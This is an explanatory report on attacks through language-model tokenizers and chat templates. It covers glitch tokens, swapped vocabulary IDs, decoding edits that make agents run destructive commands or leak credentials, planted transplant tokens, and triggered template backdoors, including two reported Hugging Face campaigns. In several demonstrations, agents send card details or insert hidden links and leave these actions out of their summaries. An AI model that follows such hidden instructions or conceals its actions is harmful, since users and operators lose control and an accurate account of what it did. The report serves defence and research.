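| GPT-NeoX 20B | its own, built from the model's training data | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | its own | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4, extended | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4, extended | 2,450 |

Comparisons between models that share a tokenizer support the explanation that glitch tokens arise when the tokenizer and the model are trained on different text. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same data for both, has 10 confirmed glitch tokens, while OLMo, which was trained on other data, has 178. Similarly, "SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, the model for which OpenAI built the vocabulary.

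Factors other than training data also affect how many tokens are under-trained. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma had 3,161 confirmed under-trained tokens and the 7-billion version had 800, although they share a tokenizer. Across all the models tested, severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

### Spam in OpenAI's vocabulary

GPT-4o introduced a new, larger vocabulary in 2024, and Land and Bartolo soon found tokens in it that seemed to come from Chinese advertisements. According to *gpt-oss*, the document OpenAI released with its open-weight models, those models use an extended version of this vocabulary with 201,088 tokens. Finke notes that GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer family, so anyone can study the open model's vectors to look for tokens that might cause problems in GPT-5.

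Finke found about 936 tokens with very short vectors. Most were reserved special tokens. The others were the bytes F5 to FF (which never occur in valid UTF-8), two more single bytes, and a five-byte sequence that appears to combine one Chinese character in an older encoding with another in UTF-8. That sequence probably came from a web page with damaged text.

The spam tokens include Chinese phrases about lotteries, gambling and pornographic websites. Unexpectedly, many have unusually long vectors, so a search for short ones would miss them. Finke asked several OpenAI models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest vectors and name the language of each, to find out which phrases the models had learned. The models recognised some and failed on many others. Claude 4, used as a comparison, always answered correctly, presumably because its tokenizer splits the phrases into more familiar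 pieces.

Finke concludes that the recognised phrases were in the models' training data and the others probably were not. If so, OpenAI's filters removed much of the spam from the models' training text but not from the tokenizer's. The recognised phrases also tended to have more search results on GitHub (a correlation of 0.448), but this is weak evidence that the text came from GitHub, since a common phrase would have more results everywhere.

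The problem also occurs in languages other than Chinese. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it output a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. The model seems to have learned something about the token's meaning but not how to reproduce the token.

### Counts for newer models

Researchers have since developed other ways to find these tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) analyses the main directions in a model's output table, without running the model. The method found a Chinese glitch token in OpenAI's larger open-weight model, but users already knew about it, and one known example is a weak test. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, 2026) searches for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next, and reports better detection than earlier methods on ten models.

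*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent counts. It had ten open models repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters, and classified a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tests. Each model failed on between 11.9% and 19.5% of its vocabulary. The newest models still had many glitch tokens, with 29,451 in Qwen3.8-27B and 36,045 in Gemma-4-31B.

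These figures come from broader and stricter tests than Land and Bartolo's, so they don't show that the problem has grown a hundredfold since 2024. Language models often have trouble with spelling and counting letters, even in familiar words, and in *GlitchPatch*, 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens failed only the counting test. The repetition test was also much stricter. It required an exact match, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed a token only if the model gave it almost no chance of appearing. On repetition alone, Llama 3.1 8B failed with 11,733 tokens, compared with the 556 that Land and Bartolo confirmed for Llama 3 8B. The newer count therefore includes tokens that a model handles imperfectly, not just the barely learned ones that the older count measured.

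There is less public evidence about the strongest closed models. *GlitchPatch* cites user reports of such behaviour in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. These reports suggest that the problem persists, but they don't show how common it is. In August 2026, mostly the same team presented *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which found that glitch tokens can also weaken models' safety training. The team reported its findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

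### Repairing a model by changing its IDs

The repair method in *GlitchPatch* gives the clearest evidence that the choice of token ID matters. When the tokenizer outputs a known glitch token, the software replaces its ID with a sequence of other IDs that spell the same bytes. The model's weights and the user's text stay unchanged.

The researchers first tried deleting the merge rules that produce glitch tokens. This repaired 37% of them in Llama 3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it damaged so many normal tokens that both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before. In Qwen's tokenizer, for example, the fragment "rastructure" is a glitch token, but BPE also needs it to build the normal token "Infrastructure". Deleting the rule that produces "rastructure" breaks "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model then fails the tests on it. A small edit to a merge list can therefore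 affect words that the editor never considered.

*GlitchPatch* avoids this by leaving the merge list unchanged and substituting IDs only after BPE has finished. For each glitch token, it tries several replacement sequences and keeps one only if it passes a series of tests. Across the ten models, it repaired 85% of the glitch tokens and reduced their average share of the vocabulary from 14.9% to 2.3%. It could not repair tokens that have no alternative spelling, such as single bytes.

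The repair also helped on more practical tasks, though by less. Across five models, average accuracy rose from 45% to 68% on copying text exactly, completing identifiers in code, and answering questions about names that contain glitch tokens.

Other methods change the model instead. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) adds a small component that activates when a glitch token appears, and reports an average repair rate of 87%. In the *GlitchPatch* comparison, the same method repaired 71%. The two papers tested different models and each found its own method best, so it is unclear which method works better.

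Changing only the IDs fixes many of these failures, so those failures do not come from the text or from a general lack of knowledge in the weights. The same model can answer correctly or wrongly depending on which sequence of IDs represents a word. Whoever controls the mapping from text to IDs therefore has some control over the model's behaviour, even if every sequence decodes to what the user typed.

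The repair also makes it harder to check a server's tokenizer against a reference tokenizer. A server with *GlitchPatch* installed deliberately sends the model different IDs from the ones used in training, so the check would report an error at every repaired token. The replacement table is another file to protect. It fits only one tokenizer and one version of the weights, so the operator has to rebuild it after any further training. Rebuilding took between 20 minutes and two hours on eight data-centre GPUs.

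## Edited vocabularies and altered model output

An attacker who edits the vocabulary can make a well-trained token stand for the wrong text, whereas glitch tokens cause problems even when the vocabulary is correct. An edit that affects encoding gives the model input that doesn't match what the user typed, and one that affects decoding changes the model's answer after the model has computed it.

### Deny and allow

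NVIDIA illustrates both kinds of change with a BERT tokenizer and the instruction "deny all unauthorized users". The unmodified tokenizer outputs 101, 9772, 2035, 24641, 5198 and 102. The first and last IDs mark the start and end of the text, and each of the others stands for one word. The ID for "deny" is 9772, and the ID for "allow", which is not in the instruction, is 3499.

In the encoding attack, someone changes the entry for "deny" to 3499, the ID for "allow". The user types "deny all unauthorized users" and sees it on the screen, but the model receives the IDs for "allow all unauthorized users". In the decoding attack, the model receives the right sentence and answers with 9772, the ID for "deny", but the edited table turns that ID into "allow". Better training could not prevent this, because the model's answer was already right.

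An investigator can tell the two attacks apart by decoding the logged token IDs with a trusted vocabulary and comparing the result with what the user saw. The input will differ if the attacker changed the encoding, and the output will differ if the attacker changed the decoding.

The altered tokenizer is unreliable for this comparison because Hugging Face's format uses one table for both encoding and decoding, and "deny" and "allow" now share the ID 3499. NVIDIA warns that the software may decode that ID as either word, so it could display "deny", which would hide the change.

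NVIDIA describes the ideal tokenizer as a bijection, a one-to-one correspondence between strings and IDs. The edit breaks this rule because two strings now share one ID and ID 9772 has no string. AutoTokenizer loads the file anyway, because the file defines the mapping and AutoTokenizer has no independent record to compare it with.

The rule applies only to the vocabulary table. A whole tokenizer often gives different texts the same IDs. This one ignores capitals, so "Deny" and "deny" get the same IDs. A loader could still reject a table with duplicate IDs, which would catch NVIDIA's edit. But this check would not detect two words that had traded IDs, because the mapping would still be one-to-one.

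### Changing what the model is told

NVIDIA's example includes no measurements of how a model responds. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) had already measured the effect of encoding changes in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*. They altered the tokenizers of nine models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5, without changing any weights. Some edits swapped a chosen word with another in the vocabulary. Others made the tokenizer add one or more tokens beside the chosen word.

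The table shows how often the edits produced the result the researchers wanted on text containing the chosen words:

| Task | Traded tokens | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentiment | 78–87% | 70–97% |
| Finding names in text | 100% | 80–92% |
| Translation | 100% | 100% |

Some of these figures are less impressive than they look. Trading tokens removes a name before the model reads the text, so the model cannot find it. The success rates on one of the two sentiment datasets are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests the test may have used as few as 32 sentences. The models are also much older than today's chatbots, which might infer what the user meant from the rest of a conversation.

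The edits had little effect on text without the chosen words. Translation scores stayed the same, and sentiment scores fell by an average of 0.74% with traded tokens and about 3% with added ones. Adding three tokens instead of two usually made the sentiment attack less successful and did more damage to ordinary text, which makes the larger edit easier to notice. Huang and colleagues explain that each added token requires more artificial word fragments in the vocabulary, and the tokenizer also uses those fragments in other words.

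Verma and Zhang warn that an attacker could also edit tokenizer files to inflate token counts, which would raise the victim's bills and use up their quotas. A bug or a wrong setting can have the same effect, so a sudden rise in token use is a reason to check the tokenizer but not evidence of an attack.

### Changing the answer afterwards

In May 2026, Divyanshu published demonstrations for HiddenLayer that target decoding in agents, which are models that can call tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent requests a tool by writing text in a fixed format, and other software reads the text and carries out the request. Changing the decoded text can therefore change what the software does.

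Each demonstration changed the text of one token, with three different effects:

- **Redirected web addresses.** Requests went through a server controlled by the researcher, which could record them and pass them on to the real site.
- **Substituted commands.** The user asked for a harmless command, but the tool received a destructive one.
- **Added tool calls.** Every tool call came with a second one that nobody had requested. In one version, the extra call sent passwords and access keys from the test environment to an outside server.

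In the second demonstration, the model reported success and named the destructive command as if it had chosen it. An agent receives its earlier output as text in the next step, so the model probably read the altered command as its own. Asking the agent what it did may therefore not reveal the tampering.

The edit applies wherever the model outputs the token, including in ordinary replies, so a user could notice that every web address in a chat had an unfamiliar beginning. The edit also did not hide the extra tool call, so the researcher had the outside server's response include an instruction to the model not to mention it.

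The attack works only if the altered file is on the machine that decodes the output and the model uses the chosen token predictably. Models can often write the same text with different tokens, and the edit has no effect when they do. The three tool attacks also require the agent's software to carry out the altered request. Software that allows only approved addresses and commands, or shows the user the final command before running it, can stop the attack even if the tokenizer is corrupted.

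People who run a model on someone else's servers depend on the operator's copy of the tokenizer. According to a Dark Reading article reposted by Blizine (2026), the flaw does not affect models run through Hugging Face's Inference API. Hugging Face did not respond to the publication's request for comment.

Divyanshu lists three affected formats. SafeTensors stores weights without executable code, and ONNX stores a model as a graph of calculations. Models in either format are vulnerable if they load their vocabulary from `tokenizer.json`. GGUF is also vulnerable, but it stores the vocabulary and weights in the same file. Editing the vocabulary would therefore change the hash of a complete GGUF file, but not that of a SafeTensors weight file.

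Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) does not remove the change, because developers normally keep the vocabulary they start with. This follows from how fine-tuning works, but Divyanshu reports no experiment on it. If the change affects encoding, training with the altered tokenizer might teach the model a new meaning for the affected ID, much as further training may have accustomed some Mistral models to the wrong splitting pattern. A change to decoding would be harder to train away, because it alters the text after the model has produced its output IDs.

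HiddenLayer sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. The post gives no success rates and reports no attacks on real users. The basic mechanism clearly works, because a decoder prints whatever text the table contains. It is unknown how often such an attack would work unnoticed in a real product.

### A token that becomes harmful in another model

A vocabulary change can also have no effect until someone combines two models. *The Trojan in the Vocabulary* by Liu, Yu and colleagues, now titled *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, describes a token that does nothing in the model it comes with but takes over the output of another.

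Developers sometimes combine models from different families, whose vocabularies only partly overlap. If a token exists in one model (the donor) but not in the other (the base), the base's vector table has no row for it. A transplant tool has to create one. The default method in mergekit, a popular toolkit for combining models, does this without any training. It first approximates the token's donor vector as a weighted sum of the donor's vectors for tokens that both models share:

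*x*(donor) ≈ *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

It then applies the same weights to the base's vectors for those shared tokens:

*x*(base) = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + …

This works if the shared tokens relate to each other in similar ways in both models, which is only roughly true. Suppose the weights are 1 and −1 and the donor's two vectors are (3, 1) and (3, 0.9). The weighted vectors almost cancel, leaving (0, 0.1). If the base's vectors for the same tokens are (3, 1) and (1, −2), the result is (2, 3), a much larger vector.

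An attacker needs only the two public models to search for weights that exploit such differences. The planted token lies in directions with little influence on the donor's output, but in the base it points in a direction that the model strongly favours, so the base keeps producing it. The attacker also chooses the text that the token prints. Liu and colleagues show that the token can flood an answer, put an insult into otherwise readable text, or add a hidden mark that identifies the model.

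The attack requires one new vocabulary entry and one new row in the donor's vector table. Unlike the NVIDIA and HiddenLayer edits, it therefore changes the donor's weight file, though only slightly. The base model, the transplant tool and the rest of the donor stay the same.

### How often the transplant attack worked

The researchers tested 65 pairs of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and SmolLM2 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. For each pair, they gave both models 256 prompts from each of three datasets and counted the answers that contained the planted token. The datasets covered general instructions, reading comprehension and school mathematics.

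Twenty of the pairs came from five small models. In ten of these, the token appeared in at least half of the base's answers on at least one dataset and in no more than 5% of the donor's answers on any dataset. In two other pairs, it never appeared in the base's answers. Results for the larger models also varied. Across six pairs of mid-sized models, each pair's highest rate averaged 54%. Random tokens added in the same way never appeared in the answers of the two bases tested, so an added token is unlikely to appear by accident.

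One small Gemma model worked as a donor against thirteen bases. The average rate exceeded 99% in eight of them, while the donor's rate never exceeded 3% on any dataset. Each base needed its own planted row, but a donor can contain several. When the researchers put five planted rows in one donor, the donor used none of them, but each of the five bases produced at least one.

Many of these combined models would have been useless even without an attack. In one pair, a clean transplant raised the base's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 26 to 596. But the attack does not depend on a transplant that was already failing. In six more worrying pairs, a clean transplant did little harm to the base, yet the attack reached between 91% and 100% on at least one dataset.

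### Defences against the transplanted token

Developers often fine-tune a combined model, which might remove the planted token. The researchers tested this on two small Qwen models using LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights. The table shows how often the token still appeared after fine-tuning.

| Model and data for further training | General instructions | Mathematics | Continuing Wikipedia text |
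|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, general instructions | 3% | 70% | 99% |
| Qwen2, programming | 6% | 55% | 96% |
| Qwen2, mathematics | 64% | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen3, general instructions | 3% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen3, programming | 3% | 1% | 91% |
| Qwen3, mathematics | 80% | 1% | 94% |

The paper concludes that fine-tuning mainly helps with prompts that resemble the training data, which describes the Qwen2 results well. But training Qwen3 on general instructions reduced the rate to 14% or less on seven of the nine test sets with reported results, including several on quite different subjects. Both models still had trouble continuing Wikipedia text, so fine-tuning is not a reliable fix, though it can help more than the paper's summary suggests.

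These two cases also provide little evidence about a hidden attack. The planted token had raised Qwen2's perplexity to 735, compared with 43 after a clean transplant and 18 before it. A developer who ran any ordinary quality test would have stopped before fine-tuning. It remains unknown whether fine-tuning removes a planted token that does little damage to the model's performance.

Merging the altered model with a clean one did not remove the new token from its answers. In two pairs, the token still appeared in at least 99.6% of answers with each of three merging methods. The clean model has no row for the token, so the software copies the planted row unchanged while it blends the other weights.

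The researchers also tried the under-trained token scanner developed from Land and Bartolo's work. Fifteen of the twenty planted tokens passed its checks for short vectors and for resemblance to unused tokens. The check for short vectors flagged the other five, but it flags the shortest 1% of every vocabulary, so a reviewer would have to find them among hundreds or thousands of harmless tokens. The scanner was built to find neglected tokens, and an attacker can design a planted token to look normal.

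Checking for a planted token works better after the transplant. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing how often each token appears before and after it, and trying nearly empty prompts to see whether a rare token dominates the output. A planted token that appears in most answers should be easy to find this way. They have not fully evaluated these defences and did not release any harmful tokenizers. The danger is limited to people who combine models from different families and accept the donor's extra tokens without testing the result.

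### Whether an attacker would bother with the tokenizer

Anyone who can replace a model's tokenizer, such as the publisher of the package, can often replace its weights too. An intruder on a company's computer may be able to do even more. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a script placed in the start-up folder of Jupyter, a program for running code in notebooks, edits the tokenizer before the model loads. But an attacker who can run scripts there could also steal data or alter the model's output directly.

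This objection is correct that editing a vocabulary gives attackers no new access, and that a company whose servers are open to intruders has more urgent problems than its tokenizer. But attackers who already have access would not necessarily choose to edit the weights instead.

Changing a model's behaviour through its weights normally takes data, computing power and some knowledge of machine learning. Huang and colleagues add that the work can create unusual network traffic and disk activity. Editing a vocabulary requires only a text editor. It is also more dependable for a decoding attack, because an edited entry produces the chosen text every time the model uses that token, while training can only make a model likely to write a particular command.

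The claim that people check tokenizers less often has weaker support. Divyanshu says security checks concentrate on malicious code, leaked secrets and tampered weights, which is plausible, but cites no survey or figures. The argument is also weaker for GGUF, where the tokenizer is not a small text file that someone can swap separately.

A vocabulary is easy to edit because it is readable, and this also makes it easy to inspect. A reviewer with the original developer's copy can list every changed entry in seconds, but nobody can find a hidden behaviour by reading billions of weights. An attacker who expects a competent review might therefore prefer to alter the weights. The vocabulary is the better target only when nobody compares the files, which is a reason to start comparing them, especially as the check takes little effort.

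Known attacks on model packages partly support both sides. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of 3.27 million public model repositories that found five malicious models. The attackers behind the main campaign controlled whole packages, yet they hid malware at the end of GGUF files and altered the chat template. They chose parts that are easy to edit, as the reply to the objection predicts, but they did not need the vocabulary.

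## Triggers planted in chat templates

Someone who edits a chat template can add whole sentences to what the model reads, whereas a vocabulary edit changes individual tokens. They can also make the template add these sentences only when certain words appear in the conversation. Researchers described this attack in July 2025. In November 2026, a security researcher reported two campaigns that used it on Hugging Face.

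### How added text gains authority

An application runs the chat template on every request to turn the conversation into a single string. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions, loops and text operations.

A chat template can add text that isn't in the conversation. Qwen2's template adds a default system message, and a malicious template can add an instruction in the same way, placing it between the markers for system text. Developers train chat models to treat text in that position as coming from the operator and to prioritize it over users' requests. The model's input doesn't indicate whether the operator or the template supplied the text.

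*BadTemplate* compared placing a hidden instruction in the system part of the string with placing it in the user part, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and five sets of texts. The instruction worked better in the system part on all five sets.

The user does not see the instruction because a chat window displays the messages, not the string the template builds from them. A safety filter that checks the user's message before the template runs will also miss the instruction. An operator could find it by logging the finished string or by decoding the token IDs with a trusted vocabulary.

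The attack works only if the software uses the template that comes with the model. Fogel (2025), who first described the attack publicly in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, notes that llama.cpp, Ollama and similar programs can use their own built-in templates instead for many standard models. Models that call tools, reason at length or process images often need a custom template, so their users have less reason to suspect an unusual one.

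### Triggers and dormant backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has hidden in a system. It activates only under a condition called the trigger, such as the presence of a phrase in the user's message.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, give a formal definition. Let *T* be the original template, *T*′ the altered one and *m* the conversation. Then:

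- *T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*) if the latest user message does not contain the trigger.
- *T*′(*m*) = the hidden instruction followed by *T*(*m*) if it does.

Without the trigger, the clean and backdoored templates produce the same string, so the backdoor doesn't affect the model's answers. Testing those answers cannot reveal the backdoor unless a tester happens to include the trigger. An attacker who puts a backdoor in the weights can't be sure that answers without the trigger will stay the same, because altered weights can affect any answer.

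The attacker can choose a trigger phrase that the intended victims are likely to type anyway, so the attacker doesn't have to send it. One template can contain different triggers for different groups. The attacker needs only an account on a site where people download models.

People commonly use files uploaded by strangers on model-sharing sites. A model's developers usually release full-precision weights, and volunteers convert them into the smaller GGUF files that most people run at home. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, with 3,130 distinct chat templates.

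### Eighteen models under four conditions

Fogel, Cohen and their colleagues at Pillar Security and Fujitsu's European research arm tested eighteen open models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, using a clean or altered template, with or without the trigger. When the altered template detected the trigger, it added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

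| Model | Accuracy with clean template and no trigger | Accuracy with altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 93% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76% | 4% |
| Average of all eighteen | 90% | 15% |

With only the trigger or only the altered template, accuracy changed by about two percentage points on average and by six at most. The paper reports the two conditions separately for three models. In the main tests of those models, the trigger phrase, an extra request in the prompt, caused most of the small change, and the altered template caused almost none, as expected from the definition.

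Many of the wrong answers would be hard to notice. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a clean model answered that he wanted his son to enter the priesthood, while the triggered model answered just as fluently that he wanted his son to become a doctor. Many readers would catch cruder errors, such as a triggered answer that gave Sydney as the capital of Australia.

In another test, the hidden instruction told the models to include a web address chosen by the researchers. With the trigger, the models included the address in 91% of answers on average when it was visible, 81% when it was in a part of the answer that a browser would not display, and 68% when it was encoded. They never included it under the other three conditions.

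The choice of serving software made little difference. The researchers repeated the tests on three models with llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and triggered accuracy was between 2% and 10% in all twelve combinations. All four programs run the template before they run the model, so the model receives the hidden instruction whichever program the user chooses.

Fogel and colleagues conclude that the better a model follows instructions, the more reliably this attack works on it, though they acknowledge they have not shown a causal link. Their results within the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families support this conclusion, since the largest model in each complied most often. Qwen3 fits less well, because its 4-billion-parameter version still answered two-thirds of the questions correctly despite being newer than Qwen2.5. Most of the tested models date from 2024, so the average of 15% is a poor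 predictor of how today's models would respond.

### Agents under hidden instructions

The same team then altered the templates of models that control software. In one demonstration, a browser agent used invented card details to buy two items from an imitation shop. The trigger was wording that normally appears on a checkout page, so the user did not need to type anything unusual. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase and reported success. It sent no card details in three runs that never reached the checkout.

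The other demonstration used OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. When the developer made a common request about finishing the product, the agent did the work but also inserted a link to the researchers' code in the web page it was building. It did not mention the link in its summary. Anyone who later opened the page would run that code in their browser, so the harm could reach people who had never used the altered model.

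These demonstrations involved only a few runs each. For broader evidence, the team tested the agent on two standard collections of agent tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, and counted how often it followed the hidden instruction.

| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, altered template without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 61% | 83% | 4% |
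| GPT-OSS 20B | 69% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19% | 16% | 7% |

In AgentDojo, the rate without the trigger never exceeded 0.8%. In Agent Security Bench, the hidden instruction was for the agent to prefer a malicious tool, and GPT-OSS sometimes chose that tool even with a clean template. The paper reports 3,868 episodes in total, but its listed sample sizes for Agent Security Bench alone add up to 6,922.

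The attack therefore worked much less consistently on agents than on factual questions. Fogel and colleagues argue that Qwen3's low rates are not a sign of safety, because the model rarely refused the hidden instruction. In about 46% of its failed AgentDojo attacks, it concentrated on the user's task. In another 28%, it ran out of tokens while reasoning, and in 15% it got the attacker's account number wrong. The researchers expect a more specific instruction to work better but did not test one on Qwen3.

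They also tested four defences against prompt injection. Three, which mark outside text as untrusted or repeat the user's request after it, made almost no difference to Mistral. The fourth, which warned the model to ignore injected instructions, reduced the attack's success on Mistral from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

These results are unsurprising because all four defences target instructions in emails, web pages or tool descriptions, but the template puts its instruction in the system text. The study did not test defences that restrict what an agent can do. For example, a browser agent that could contact only the shop's own address could not have sent the card details to the researchers' server.

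### BadTemplate and the model as detector

In the experiments by Fogel and colleagues, the template checks for the trigger. *BadTemplate*, by researchers at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, uses a simpler design in which the template adds the hidden instruction to every conversation and the model checks for the trigger. The model's input therefore differs from the clean version even when the backdoor is inactive.

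The researchers gave six open models five classification tasks: judging sentiment, detecting spam text messages, and sorting news stories, encyclopedia entries and product reviews by topic. The hidden instruction was to choose a particular label whenever a certain word or sentence appeared.

The test texts were spread evenly across the labels, so a model unaffected by the instruction would still output the attacker's label by chance, at a rate of 50% in a task with two labels. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a trigger word produced the attacker's label in more than 99% of cases on sentiment, spam and news, but in 36% on product reviews, compared with 17% by chance. Mistral Small output the attacker's label for reviews no more often than expected by chance, and its accuracy on ordinary spam messages fell from 77% to 52%.

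*BadTemplate* compares its attack with an older method that puts one, two or three misleading examples in the prompt. The new attack usually did much better, but the older method is a weak baseline because it rarely beat chance by much.

The researchers also report success rates of 91% to 100% on three commercial models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. They could not change these models' chat templates, so they put the instruction in the system prompt. The results show that these models obey hidden system instructions, but are not evidence that an outsider could tamper with a commercial service.

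To test whether a language model could detect the altered templates, the team asked GPT-4o whether each one contained harmful instructions. They tested 40 combinations of four models, two kinds of trigger and five tasks, and asked about each one five times. GPT-4o flagged the altered templates in 15 of 200 attempts (7.5%), and never flagged 35 of the 40. It flagged no clean templates.

This is a poor result for one 2024 model with one set of detection instructions. The test was also hard, because a rule about how to label a sentence looks less harmful than an order to steal passwords. The result does not show how well a current model would do, or whether GPT-4o would have caught a more obvious attack.

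### What the platform's scanners look for

Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and its automatic scans raised no warnings. They then removed the models. *BadTemplate* reports that the platform's checks missed its altered templates as well.

The scanners look for known malware, files that run code when a program opens them, and suspicious binary content. An altered template contains only readable text and ordinary template commands, so the scanners can miss it even when they work as designed.

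A repository often contains several GGUF versions of one model. In 2025, Fogel found that Hugging Face's website displayed the template from only the first file, so a careful user could read a harmless template there and then download a file with a different one.

Pillar reported the problem to Hugging Face on June 6, 2025. A week later, the company replied that the problem was how its site displays templates, not a vulnerability, and that it would consider the issue in future designs. The developer of LM Studio, a popular application for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for choosing models they trust. Pillar sells a product that detects malicious templates, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but others can check its scanner results by repeating the upload.

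In February 2026, *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) still described the number of tampered templates in circulation as an open question. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson, at the software company Splunk, had looked for them in about 156,000 GGUF models, using data from January 2026. The survey read only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, where the template is stored. Removing duplicates left about 50 templates worth inspecting. Hodgkinson found nothing malicious and so called the attack a "plausible but currently unexploited risk".

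### Two campaigns on Hugging Face

Ten months later, Düzgün reported the first known cases for the security project Malspark. The scan on November 26, 2026 covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running any. Hugging Face had counted 2,428 downloads of the five models by the next day.

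Most repositories on the site contain no GGUF files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 do, so about one GGUF repository in 45,000 was malicious.

Two of the models, with 1,946 of the downloads, came from an account called Mir2k. The account added a Windows program to the end of each model file, a part that llama.cpp and similar software never read, so the models loaded and answered normally. The program runs only if someone extracts and starts it. It then steals browser passwords, targets cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and mines cryptocurrency.

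The account uploaded the files on November 22 and 24 with harmless templates and replaced the templates on November 26. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it. People who downloaded the files before the change received the program but not the instruction, so the download count does not show how many people were exposed to the complete attack.

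The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model aimed at people interested in security. Its template did use a trigger, a phrase that begins many ordinary questions. When the phrase appeared, the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script, addressed to any agent that could run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

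Both campaigns were easier to notice than the laboratory attacks. Mir2k's template had no trigger, so every answer began with an unexplained command, and timdedid's trigger was so common that it would have activated constantly. The attacks also needed a user to run the command, or an agent that followed the instruction and had permission to act on it. Nobody has reported how often the timdedid model follows the instruction. It has 1.7 billion parameters, while the smallest model in the agent tests by Fogel and colleagues had eight billion.

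### What others could confirm

Düzgün also publishes gguf-radar, a free tool that detects this kind of tampering, and therefore benefits from attention to the problem, but some independent evidence exists. For *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, an article on the German site KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) queried Hugging Face's API on November 29 and found that the company had disabled all five repositories. Cornelißen also found a copy of the timdedid model, downloaded 173 times, on Ollama, another distribution site. Its hash matched the one Düzgün had published.

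These checks confirm that the repositories existed, that Hugging Face acted against them, and that a file with the published hash was still circulating, but they do not confirm the analysis of the Windows program. Faisal reports that Hugging Face disabled the repositories for breaching its content policy. Three of the five had no malware in the file, only an altered template, so the company appears to treat a malicious template as grounds for removal even though it had declined to call the display problem a vulnerability.

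*本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (2026), an article in the established Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, and ThreatRoundup both attribute the findings to Malspark, so the press coverage adds less evidence than its volume suggests.

The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person can download a model several times, and automated systems download models too. In another malware case on the site, heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* reports that the attackers probably generated some of the 244,000 downloads themselves to raise the repository's ranking. Faisal cites a later count of 2,807 for the five GGUF models, which has the same limitation. Cornelißen points out that nobody knows how many computers were infected.

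The figure of five could also be too low. The scan covered only public repositories on one site and could find only what matched its rules. Fogel and colleagues warn that an attacker who expects such a scan can disguise a template's logic. Hodgkinson's empty result and Düzgün's five cases are consistent with an attack that was absent or very rare until late 2026, but neither survey can rule out well-hidden cases.

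Other scanners would probably not have found these models. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and scanners for unsafe model files did not flag them. According to Cornelißen, Hugging Face's malware scan checks only files smaller than 2 GB. One of Mir2k's models has nine billion parameters, which take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits each.

### Why sandboxing the template engine does not help

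A template is a program, so template engines need a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do to the computer it runs on. A flaw, CVE-2024-34359, let a malicious template run its own code on the user's machine until developers blocked the features that made this possible.

A template backdoor needs none of those features because it only adds text to a string, which every chat template has to do. The damage comes later, when the model follows the added instruction. A sandbox that prevented templates from adding text would also stop them from marking the user's turn. Düzgün notes that llama.cpp and similar programs already run templates in a restricted engine, and that neither campaign had to escape from it.

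Restricting the agent that acts on the model's output helps. The timdedid attack needed an agent with permission to run commands, and the hidden instruction can do much less harm through an agent without that permission. But this doesn't protect people who only read the answers, because a model doesn't need tools to give false facts in fluent prose.

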